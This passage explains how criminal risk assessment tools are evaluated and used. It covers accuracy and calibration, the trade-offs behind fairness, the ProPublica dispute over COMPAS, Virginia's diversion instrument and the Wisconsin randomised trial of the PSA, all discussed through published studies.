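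Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial instruments, taken from *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), a review of 11 studies of six instruments. For sentencing, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 participants and no involvement by the tool's developers. AUCs for the LSI-R ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. Although the pretrial and sentencing ranges largely overlap, the pretrial reviewers called their results typically good to excellent and the sentencing reviewers called theirs poor to moderate. There is no agreed minimum AUC that a tool should reach before a court relies on it.

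The sentencing figures are also less reliable than they look. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 studies behind that range as having a high risk of bias. In most of the American studies, researchers could search the records of only one state, so a person who reoffended in another state could be counted as not having reoffended. Small studies and studies by a tool's own developers tended to report higher AUCs.

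The judge also wants to know whether the tool is well calibrated. If it is, about 10% of the people it assigns a 10% risk will reoffend. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a designer halved every estimated probability, the AUC would stay the same. Fazel and colleagues point out that a "high risk" group could have an actual reoffending rate of 30% or 70%, and the AUC alone would not show which.

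Only two of the 36 studies in their full review reported calibration, both for Static-99, an instrument for sexual offences. In one of them, the tool predicted 190 reoffenders for every 100 observed. Calibration can also fail when a tool is used in a new place. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the OxRec instrument on 1,770 people. Its AUC was 0.71, but its probabilities fitted well only after they updated the model. A court that borrows an instrument from another state should therefore check its percentages against local cases, even if the instrument ranked people well in that state.

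### What a cut-off does to 1,000 people

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 offenders, 300 will reoffend within two years. A tool flags 60% of those 300 as high risk, and 30% of the other 700. It therefore flags 390 people, of whom 180 (46%) will reoffend and 210 won't.

The label is somewhat informative, since only 120 of the 610 people not labelled high risk (20%) reoffend. But more than half of those labelled high risk would not have reoffended. This performance is typical, since the tool's AUC with only two categories is 0.65, which is within both of the reviewed ranges.

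Simple accuracy would be a poor measure of the tool. The tool classifies 670 people correctly, 180 by flagging them and 490 by not flagging them. A useless tool that rated everyone low risk would classify 700 correctly.

The same scores give different results if someone moves the cut-off. The table adds two invented alternatives:

| Cut-off | Flagged | Flagged people who reoffend | Wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
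|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 590 | 240 (41%) | 350 | 60 |
| Middle | 390 | 180 (46%) | 210 | 120 |
| High | 225 | 120 (53%) | 105 | 180 |

If wrongly flagging one person is as bad as missing one reoffender, the high cut-off is best, with 285 errors against 330 and 410 for the other two. But few people weigh the two errors equally. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a missed reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At 2.6, the low cut-off is best and the high one worst. The ratio can't be calculated from the records of the 1,000 people, because it depends on how much needless imprisonment a society will accept to prevent a crime.

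### Two groups with different reoffending rates

Suppose the tool scores two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 40% reoffend, and in group B, 20%. To be fair to both groups, the designers start by giving them equal error rates, so the tool flags 60% of reoffenders and 30% of everyone else in each group. The last column shows what has to change for the label to mean the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

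| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 240 of 400 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Others flagged | 180 of 600 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 90 of 800 (11%) |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 57% | 33% | 57% |

If a tool has the same error rates for two groups, "high risk" means a 57% chance of reoffending in group A and a 33% chance in group B. A judge who treats the label the same way for both groups will be too hard on people in group B. If the designers instead make the label mean a 57% chance in both groups, then among people who would never reoffend, those in group A are nearly three times as likely to be labeled high risk as those in group B.

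Better engineering cannot remove the conflict so long as predictions remain imperfect. Chouldechova set out the equation behind it:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and $p$ is the group's reoffending rate, or base rate. The tool correctly flags a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group and wrongly flags a share $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$. Dividing the second share by the first gives $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$, and rearranging gives the equation. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but a different $p$, their false positive rates must differ.

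Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities, without a cut-off. They required calibration within each group, the same average score $x$ for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score $y$ for non-reoffenders in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate $p$, so $px+(1-p)y=p$, which rearranges to $y=p(1-x+y)$. If the groups' base rates differ, this equation can hold for both only when $y=0$ and $x=1$, so that every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

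The proof applies whether a person or a program assigns the probabilities. A judge who estimates risk in her head faces the same conflict, although nobody can measure it unless she writes her estimates down.

### The ProPublica dispute over COMPAS

These proofs grew out of a public dispute. *Machine Bias*, by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), opened with two people arrested for petty theft in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, had a record of juvenile misdemeanours and scored 8 on COMPAS. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse. One such pair proves little, since even an instrument with an AUC of 0.70 scores the person who reoffends lower than the person who doesn't in three pairs out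 of ten.

The stronger evidence came from the records of more than 7,000 people whom police in Broward County had arrested in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted medium and high scores together as higher risk, and compared them with new arrests over two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
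| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| People labelled higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica took the top two rows as evidence of bias against black defendants. Northpointe replied that the right comparison was the bottom row, where the label meant nearly the same for both groups. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed that when reoffending rates differ this much, an instrument whose label means the same for both groups must have unequal error rates. Some critics had blamed the imbalance in error rates on ProPublica's low cut-off, but she found that it remained at a higher one.

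A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in the data. ProPublica had dropped non-reoffenders whom it could not follow for two full years but had kept reoffenders whom it could not follow for that long. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and inflated the figures in the bottom row of the table, but it hardly affected the error rates on which ProPublica had based its accusation.

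The error rates did differ between groups, even though the label meant roughly the same thing for each. A court cannot have both kinds of equality while the base rates differ, and arithmetic alone cannot show which one matters more. For a defendant who would not have reoffended, the false positive rate seems the natural measure, because it is his chance of getting a damaging label he doesn't deserve. The judge sentencing a labelled defendant, however, needs the label to mean the same thing whoever he is.

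The base rates are also open to dispute because they count arrests. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups, A and B, commit new crimes, but the police arrest every reoffender in A and only half of those in B. The records will show rates of 40% and 20%, and a tool perfectly calibrated to them will rate group B as half as dangerous as group A. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue against defenders of COMPAS that reliable figures exist for who gets arrested, but not for who commits crimes. They argue that if rearrest is a biased measure, a fairness correction that makes a tool worse at predicting rearrest may not make it worse at predicting what courts care about.

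Using causal methods on ProPublica's data, they also conclude that common models enlarge the racial bias already in the records. Those records cover people COMPAS had already scored, so the finding applies more to models fitted to such data than to COMPAS's own undisclosed formula.

COMPAS is also only one instrument. The pretrial review by Desmarais and Zottola's group found that predictive validity was generally similar across racial and ethnic groups, though three comparisons found it notably lower for defendants of colour. ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests. It did not compare decisions made with and without the scores, so its figures could not show that COMPAS changed what happened to anyone in Broward County.

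### Choices made before the judge sees the score

Other people decide what counts as reoffending before Pike's judge reads "high risk of reoffending". ProPublica's count in *Machine Bias* included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. An instrument that predicts any new arrest can rate a person high risk because he is likely to be arrested for a minor offence, while the judge may picture another burglary. An instrument that predicts convictions would leave out charges that a court dismissed, but it would also miss crimes that prosecutors could not prove.

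The designers also choose the inputs, including which facts to leave out. Of the people COMPAS rated high risk in Broward County, ProPublica found that about 61% of the men reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of the women. A judge who assumed the label meant the same risk for both would overestimate the danger from women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. Adding gender to an instrument can correct the error, but it gives a man a higher score than a woman with the same record.

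The cut-off is the third of these choices, and the easiest for a court to change because the tool doesn't have to be rebuilt. If Pike's judge had seen "46 in 100 people with this score were rearrested within two years", she could have decided for herself whether that was high. When a judge sees only a category, whoever set the cut-off has already made that decision. The percentage would still depend on the outcome and inputs the designers chose, and she could question those choices only if the report explained them.

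### Starr's objection and the defenders' reply

The best-known case against the inputs to risk scores is *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (Starr, 2014). Sonja Starr, a law professor, accepts the use of data in criminal justice but objects to letting gender, poverty, family background or neighbourhood affect whether and for how long a person goes to prison. Most people would be appalled if a judge announced that she was adding three months to a sentence because the defendant was unemployed. An instrument that gives points for unemployment can have the same effect, and its scientific language makes this harder to notice.

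Starr bases her legal argument on the Equal Protection Clause, the part of the U.S. Constitution that limits unequal treatment by the state. She argues that the U.S. Supreme Court, in cases on gender and on poor defendants, has refused to let even a statistically sound generalisation about a group justify treating its members worse. A model may estimate the average reoffending rate of people like Pike quite precisely, while whether Pike will reoffend remains very uncertain. She adds that designers could drop the disputed facts with little loss of predictive power. Her objection applies fully to Pike's instrument, which scores employment, but much less to the PSA, where every factor except age concerns charges, convictions, past sentences or missed hearings.

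Starr also argues that the instruments predict the wrong thing. A judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know how the sentence will change the risk. Suppose half the people with Pike's score reoffend, but 18 months in prison would make him lose his job and leave him with a 55% risk afterwards, while probation with drug treatment would lower it to 40%. The high score would then be a reason for prison only because he could not reoffend in the community during those 18 months. An instrument that predicts reoffending without comparing sentences cannot show the judge which sentence would reduce his risk more. This criticism would apply even if the predictions were perfect and used only criminal history.

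Defenders reply that judges predict anyway. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, note that a judge at a pretrial hearing often has only a few minutes to weigh a person's danger to the public, with or without an instrument. They argue that instruments should be compared with unaided human judgment, which has its own biases. They add that a published table at least shows the weight of each fact and is easier to correct than a judge's habits. Slobogin (2021), who endorsed the open letter their article draws on, makes a similar case for sentencing. *Preventive Justice* argues that instruments can constrain subjective judgments by judges and parole boards that might otherwise disfavour people of colour.

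This is a good answer to anyone who thinks sentencing without scores would be free of group generalisations. A judge could look at Pike, assume that young men without steady work usually steal again, and cite only the seriousness of the burglary as her reason. But the claim of openness holds only for instruments that disclose how they work, as the PSA does and COMPAS does not. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin themselves say that defendants must see the full scoring and be able to contest it.

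The question of whether instruments also predict better than judges is less settled than either side suggests. Starr found no persuasive evidence that they do, while Desmarais, Monahan and Austin cite decades of research in favour of statistical prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who also reviewed later work, found mixed results. In a simulation of bail decisions, Kleinberg and another group of co-authors (2018) estimated that a machine-learning model could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. That model is far more elaborate than the points tables used in most courts, so the estimate indicates what prediction could achieve but does not measure how well present instruments perform. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied the PSA itself and found that its recommendations misclassified more people than judges did on their own.

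Lawson et al. (2024) reviewed 21 articles on 13 instruments, most of them for pretrial screening, and found no strong evidence that the instruments had widened racial or ethnic disparities in legal decisions. This finding is milder than Starr's warnings might suggest, but it does not answer her objection to scoring poverty or gender, which concerns the reasons for a sentence as well as overall outcomes.

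Starr had anticipated the reply that judges predict risk anyway, and answered that a score may change how much weight they give that prediction. In a small experiment, she gave participants two versions of the same crime, with one defendant less to blame but statistically riskier. Participants without scores gave the longer sentence to the more blameworthy defendant, while those with scores gave it to the riskier one. She called the result tentative and warned that judges in real cases might act differently.

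Slobogin would reduce this danger by limiting how scores are used. Under his proposal, the seriousness of the crime sets a range of punishment, and a prisoner leaves at the bottom of that range unless an instrument shows a high risk of violent crime. If Pike deserved between 12 and 24 months, he would go home after 12, because a general "high risk of reoffending" would not be enough to keep him in prison.

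## Turning a score into a recommended sentence

Slobogin's proposal would free Pike after 12 months, while the form in Pike's court recommends prison for anyone who scores 8 or more. Both rules could use the same score, which estimates what Pike will do. Somebody still has to write a rule that turns this estimate into advice for the judge.

### Cut-offs, grids and ranges

The simplest rule is a cut-off, like the one in Pike's court.

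A grid adds a second consideration, usually the gravity of the offence. The US federal sentencing guidelines use a table with 43 offence levels down the side and six categories of criminal history across the top. Each cell contains a range in months. An offender at level 13 with three criminal history points has a range of 15 to 21 months. A fourth point moves him one column to the right, to a range of 18 to 24 months.

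A score can also widen the recommended range. Virginia does this for sexual offences, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). A score of 28 to 33 raises the top of the guideline range by 50%, a score of 34 to 43 raises it by 100%, and a higher score raises it by 300%, while the bottom stays the same. If the ordinary range is two to six years, a person with 33 points can get up to nine years within the guidelines and a person with 34 points up to twelve, though no finding about reoffending justifies three more years for one extra point.

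To see what the rule adds to the forecast, suppose that past records in Pike's state show these rates of rearrest:

| Score | Rearrested within two years | Advice with the cut-off at 8 | Advice with the cut-off at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35% | Probation | Probation |
| 7 | 40% | Probation | Probation |
| 8 | 46% | Prison | Probation |
| 9 | 52% | Prison | Prison |

Pike's forecast is 46% under both cut-offs, but the advice changes from prison to probation. Let $r$ be how many times worse a missed reoffender is than a false alarm, and $p$ the probability of reoffending. Probation then has an expected cost of $pr$ and prison an expected cost of $1-p$, so prison is the better choice when

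$$p>\frac{1}{1+r}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the cut-off should be 9. If releasing a reoffender is 1.2 times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold falls to about 45% and the cut-off should be 8. If it is 2.6 times as bad, the lowest estimate Chouldechova cited, the threshold falls to 28%, and even Pike's corrected score of 6 would lead to a recommendation of prison. The formula is crude because it assumes that prison prevents the crime and leaves out what Pike deserves.

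A legislature can also set a quota, such as the safest quarter of offenders. The recommendation for each person then depends partly on who else the courts are sentencing. If more people with long records came before the courts, someone with Pike's record could move into the safest quarter without becoming any safer.

### Virginia's instrument for nonviolent offenders

Virginia began with a quota of this kind. In 1994 it abolished parole, required prisoners to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, legislators asked the new sentencing commission whether a risk assessment instrument could identify the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders bound for prison or jail. After a pilot, courts across the state began using the instrument in July 2002. The Model Penal Code, an influential model statute, calls Virginia the leading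 innovator among American states in using risk assessment to divert people from prison (quoted in Garrett and Monahan, *Judging Risk*, 2020).

The 2002 instrument was a points table, based on 1,500 earlier cases, that predicted whether a person would be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. It covered drug, larceny and fraud offenders who had no violent convictions and whose guideline sentence was prison or jail, so Pike's burglary would have excluded him. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more previous terms in jail or prison. Gender, employment and marital status also counted.

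A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets and, if the score is below the cut-off, ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet, just below the guideline range. The alternative may be probation or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison, and is a sentence without custody for someone facing jail. A judge has to turn to the later pages to find the exact score, and the worksheets don't give a probability of reoffending.

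The judge keeps full formal authority. Virginia's guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who goes outside them must give written reasons. When the box for an alternative sentence is ticked, both the alternative and the ordinary range count as following the guidelines, so a judge can ignore the box without explaining why. A 2025 Virginia statute on AI tools in criminal justice also leaves these decisions to people.

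The state changed the advice for some scores when it raised the cut-off by three points on 1 July 2004. A defendant who scored one point too high for the recommendation on 30 June would have received it the next day, with the same record and the same forecast.

Virginia has since replaced the instrument with two others, one for drug offenses and one for larceny and fraud, and dropped the questions about employment and marriage. In the year to June 2025, officials assessed 4,225 people and recommended an alternative for 49% of them.

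### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

It would be misleading to compare everyone who got the recommendation with everyone who didn't. People with higher scores generally had worse records and would have received longer sentences anyway. Regression discontinuity avoids this problem by comparing people just either side of the cut-off. They are nearly alike, but only those on one side have a ticked box. In its simplest form, the calculation is

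$$Y_i=\alpha+\beta_1 s_i+\beta_2 H_i+\beta_3 s_iH_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is a person's sentence and $s_i$ is the distance of the score from the cut-off. $H_i$ is 1 for people who scored too high for the recommendation and 0 for the others. The terms with $\beta_1$ and $\beta_3$ let sentences rise gradually with the score, at a different rate on each side of the cut-off, and $\beta_2$ is the sudden jump there.

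Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, applied this method to Virginia's records. The comparison would be unreliable if officers had adjusted scores to get the result they wanted, because people just below the cut-off might then differ from people just above it in ways the records don't show. The researchers found no obvious cluster of scores on either side of the cut-off, and no jump there in age, race, criminal record or guideline sentence.

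People just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article reports a difference in sentence length of about 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of just under 11 months.

A one-point difference in score is almost no evidence of how dangerous someone is, so the jump is mainly a response to the box. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in which a lenient recommendation applied below a sharp cut-off, and found that recommendations can change decisions by shifting judges' incentives as well as by conveying a prediction. A judge who releases someone with a ticked box can point to the recommendation if that person commits another crime.

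The form influenced judges, but only to a limited extent. Judges diverted only 44% of the people the form recommended for diversion, and 16% of those it didn't. Garrett and Monahan found a similar share, 42%, among low-risk offenders in 2016, and judges told them there were too few alternatives. For example, a recommendation for drug treatment is of little use in a county without a treatment programme.

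Judges did not really make some of these decisions. Most felony convictions follow guilty pleas, and the prosecutor and defence can see the form while they negotiate. If they agree on probation because of the ticked box and the judge approves the deal, the study counts their choice as the judge's response.

### Effects on imprisonment and reoffending

A jump at the cut-off shows that the box affected people near the cut-off, but not whether Virginia sent fewer people to prison. To find that out, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences after 2002 for eligible defendants with the change for defendants the instrument didn't cover. If the incarceration rate had fallen by four percentage points in the first group and two in the second, they would have attributed a fall of two percentage points to the instrument.

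Neither the working paper nor the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), found a detectable reduction in incarceration from the instrument. The estimated increase in the incarceration rate was 0.3 points in the working paper and about one point in the published article's appendix, and neither estimate was statistically significant.

The box changed sentences at the cut-off but not the total, because judges also responded when it was blank. Compared with the middle fifth of defendants by predicted score, sentences fell by about 7% in the lowest-risk fifth and rose by about 10% in the highest. Judges seem to have treated a blank box as a reason for a harsher sentence, although legislators had meant the box only as a reason for leniency.

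The instrument for sexual offences also had an unintended effect. Although it could only lengthen the recommended range, the 2019 paper found that sentences for rape fell by about 24% after its introduction. The researchers' preferred explanation, suggested by several judges, is that a low score gives a judge who wants to be lenient some protection from public anger.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another Virginia study, by Yi-Jen Ho, of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. The recommendation made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. These figures are for people who got the recommendation, so they are compatible with the finding on total incarceration. The total can stay the same if people who didn't get the recommendation receive longer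 sentences.

Ho also argues that following the recommendation reduced reoffending. About 14% of people reoffended when the judge accepted a recommended alternative, against nearly 26% when the judge chose incarceration instead. This is weak evidence, because judges may have jailed the people who were more likely to reoffend anyway. Stevenson and Doleac largely avoid this problem by comparing people on either side of the cut-off, and they find a difference in the opposite direction. People just above the cut-off, who went to prison or jail more often, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing. However, some of them were locked up for part of that time, and the difference in new convictions was not statistically significant.

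If the instrument had moved prison places from safer people to more dangerous ones, reoffending should have fallen even with the same number of prisoners. The appendix to the published article gives 18 estimates of the effect on reoffending, measured by charges or convictions over periods from six months to seven years. None shows a statistically significant fall.

Weak prediction is part of the explanation. The instrument's AUC was 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. A more elaborate machine-learning model that used more data and included race reached only 0.59. The researchers note that AUC tends to be lower when the people in a sample are similar, as these nonviolent offenders were, but a court that wants to sort such offenders still has to use a tool this weak.

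### Young defendants and full compliance

The other part of the explanation is that judges had goals besides locking up the people most likely to reoffend. Defendants under 23 got sentences nearly a quarter shorter than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence.

The judges were more likely showing mercy than responding to something about these defendants that the points table missed. Stevenson and Doleac tested this with their own risk score, built from a wider set of records, and it did not predict when judges would depart from the recommendation. However, the test could not cover anything unrecorded that the judges saw in the courtroom.

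The instrument still made things worse for young defendants. Their incarceration rate rose by about 4 points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by about 12%. To find out how much judges had softened the effect, the researchers simulated a court that always followed the recommendation. In the working paper, the relative rise in incarceration was then 15 points instead of 4. The appendix to the published article tries several definitions of full compliance, which give between 8 and 16 points. Two of them show where the increase comes from:

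| Rule | Incarceration of all eligible defendants | Under-23s relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|
| What judges did | No significant change | Up 4 to 5 points |
| No custody for anyone rated low risk | Down 19 points | Up 12 points |
| The same, but a year in jail if the guideline sentence was prison | Down 7 points | Up 8 points |

The 15 points are a gap between two age groups, not the number of extra young people in every hundred whom a court that followed the recommendations would have locked up. Under the rule in the table's second row, nobody's sentence gets longer, because people above the cut-off keep the sentences they actually received. The gap grows because most of those set free are older. It reaches 16 points only when the simulation also removes the leniency that judges showed to individual defendants above the cut-off.

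Judicial discretion therefore protected some young people from a recommendation based heavily on their age. But judges also jailed many older people whom the state had identified as low risk, which kept the age gap small without helping anyone. A legislature that wanted both fewer prisoners and leniency for the young could have removed age from the points table or set a higher cut-off for people under 23.

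### Race and the decline in use

Race was not an input, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Previous incarceration and employment were two of the largest contributors to the difference in scores. The working paper found no evidence that the instrument widened the racial gap in sentences statewide. Judges had already been giving black defendants harsher sentences before 2002. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a relative increase of up to 12% in black defendants' sentences.

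The results were worse in the courts that responded most strongly to the cut-off, where black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants' sentences. Part of this came from the scores and part from judges, who were more willing to excuse a high score in a white defendant. Ho found that judges also more often declined to give low-scoring black defendants the recommended alternative. Judges' discretion softened the instrument's effect on young defendants but did not reliably do so for black defendants.

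The box also seems to have lost influence. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Perhaps the effect of the training faded, or judges tried the instrument and did not find it useful. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the result, and one judge told researchers that using it was like going to a psychic.

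By the year to June 2025, the share had risen again, to 49.3%, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission. About a third of those alternatives were jail terms in place of prison. The higher share may not mean that the newer instruments have more influence, because judges might have diverted many of the same people without the form's recommendation. The commission's headline figure is even less informative about that influence. The commission counts 88% of the assessed cases as following the guidelines, including those in which the form recommended an alternative but the judge imposed a prison sentence within the ordinary range.

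### Anchoring and the federal guidelines

Virginia's box gives the judge a category, but other recommendations name a number, such as the 18 months the probation officer proposed for Pike. A number may influence a judge differently because of anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to end up close to the first figure they considered, even if it is irrelevant.

*Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), by the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, reports the best-known experiments on anchoring in sentencing. German legal professionals read a written case and chose a sentence. In the first experiment, which used a rape case, they imagined that a journalist had phoned to ask whether the sentence would be higher or lower than either one year or three years. Those asked about three years gave an average sentence of 33 months, and those asked about one year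 gave 25 months.

The next two experiments used a case of repeated shoplifting and made it obvious that the number was irrelevant. In one, participants read a prosecutor's demand after the researchers told them it was chosen at random. In the other, participants threw a pair of dice without knowing that the dice were loaded to total either 3 or 9. They said whether the sentence should be more or fewer months than the total, then chose a sentence. The average was 5.3 months on probation after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9. Experienced professionals were no less influenced by the number.

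A fourth experiment, which tested how this happens, found that arguments against the defendant came to mind more easily after a high number. This makes anchoring hard to detect from a judge's written reasons. If the officer's figure of 18 months leads Pike's judge to think first of the break-in and only later of his youth, her reasons can be honest even though a different starting number would have changed the sentence.

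In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, but judges must still calculate the range and consider it. *Peugh v. United States* (2013) shows how strongly the range can still influence a sentence. When Peugh committed bank fraud, the range for his conduct was 30 to 37 months. By the time he was sentenced, it was 70 to 87 months, and the judge gave him 70. The Supreme Court held that using the later, harsher range was unconstitutional, even though the range was only advisory. The majority cited data showing that when a guideline range moves, sentences tend to move with it.

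This pattern is consistent with anchoring but does not prove it. Federal judges have legal reasons to stay near the range, such as the duty to explain a departure and the risk of an appeal, and they may also think the range is right. Crystal Yang, a law professor, found in a 2014 study that sentencing differences between federal judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. If the number alone had kept sentences similar, making it non-binding should have made little difference. She also found that judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the mandatory system, which suggests habit plays a part.

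How far these findings apply to software depends on what the software shows the judge. A program that proposes "18 months" resembles the prosecutor's demand in the German experiments, so it would probably influence judges too. A label such as "high risk", or a ticked box in Virginia, gives no number of months to anchor on. The Virginia judge also sees the guideline range just above the box, but that range would be there without the instrument.

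The experiments also used numbers that carried no information, so any movement towards them was an error. But a recommendation from a well-tested program may be informative, and a judge who moves towards it may be improving the sentence. To separate anchoring from reasonable reliance, researchers would have to vary the recommended number while keeping everything the judge knows about the offender the same.

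The participants in Germany also saw only one number, in one invented case, while Virginia's judges saw the form in case after case and seem to have paid less attention to it over time. A judge who learns to distrust a tool may still be swayed by its number, but she can't learn to distrust it if she doesn't know where the number came from. In Pike's court, a program could suggest 18 months to the officer, and the judge would then receive the figure as the officer's own recommendation.

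## When judges follow a tool and when they override it

As Virginia's compliance figures illustrate, a count of how often judges agree with a tool does not measure the tool's influence.

### Agreement and influence

How often a judge agrees with a tool can overstate its influence on her decisions. Suppose a tool gives advice in 100 cases and the judge agrees with it in 70 (these numbers are invented). If she would have reached the recommended result in 65 of the same cases without the tool, it probably changed only about five decisions.

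Even the 65 may be partly due to chance. If the tool recommends release for 80 people out of 100, and a judge who never opened the report releases 80 for reasons unrelated to the score, the judge will still appear to follow the tool in about 68 cases. Both will choose release in 64 (80% of 80) and detention in four (20% of 20).

Overrides are just as hard to interpret. The judge who departs from the advice in 30 cases may have weighed the score and rejected it, or may not have looked at it. The change in agreement can also understate a tool's influence. If the advice leads the judge to follow it in 15 cases where she would have decided differently, and to reject it in ten where she would have agreed, agreement rises only from 65 cases to 70, although 25 decisions have changed.

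Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. Both figures reflect agreement as judges remember it. To measure the tool's influence, researchers need comparable cases that judges decided without it.

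### The Wisconsin trial

The first randomised field trial of a risk assessment instrument in the criminal courts used cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published points table for pretrial release. At the first hearing after an arrest, a court official called a commissioner chose between a signature bond, which lets a person go home without paying, and cash bail, which the person must deposit to get out of jail. A local matrix turned the PSA scores into a recommendation of one or the other.

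In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the scores for all of them. The commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them for even-numbered cases, and decided odd-numbered cases without it.

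Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, counting only the first hearing for each person. Their counts give these results:

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
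| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time without the printout, so most of the agreement would have existed anyway. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate with the printout.) The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. It led to more cash bail where the tool recommended it and less where it didn't. These changes cancelled out, so the overall share of people on cash bail hardly changed.

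Whether the decisions became more accurate is harder to establish. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But because the case number decided who got the printout, the share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Each of these people either got a signature bond or was an unnecessary bail case. If the printout raises the share who got a signature bond and behaved well, it must lower the share of unnecessary bail by the same amount. So

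$$\Delta\text{errors}=\Delta(\text{signature bond, trouble})-\Delta(\text{signature bond, no trouble})$$

and the court records contain both terms on the right. In the raw counts that Imai and colleagues published, 22.4% of people in the group without the printout got a signature bond and were accused of a new crime, against 21.3% in the group with it. The share who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble was 52.4% without the printout and 53.1% with it. Errors therefore fell by less than two points, which is well within the range of chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant gain for missed hearings, new crimes or violent crimes. However, the margin of error on these raw counts is about seven points either way, so the trial could have missed an improvement of a few points.

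Following the tool every time would have led to worse decisions. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the commissioner imposed it in about 25%, and the additional bail would have fallen mostly on people who would have caused no trouble. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and its decisions would also have led to more unnecessary bail than the commissioner's. Newer models are far more capable, so this result may not apply to them.

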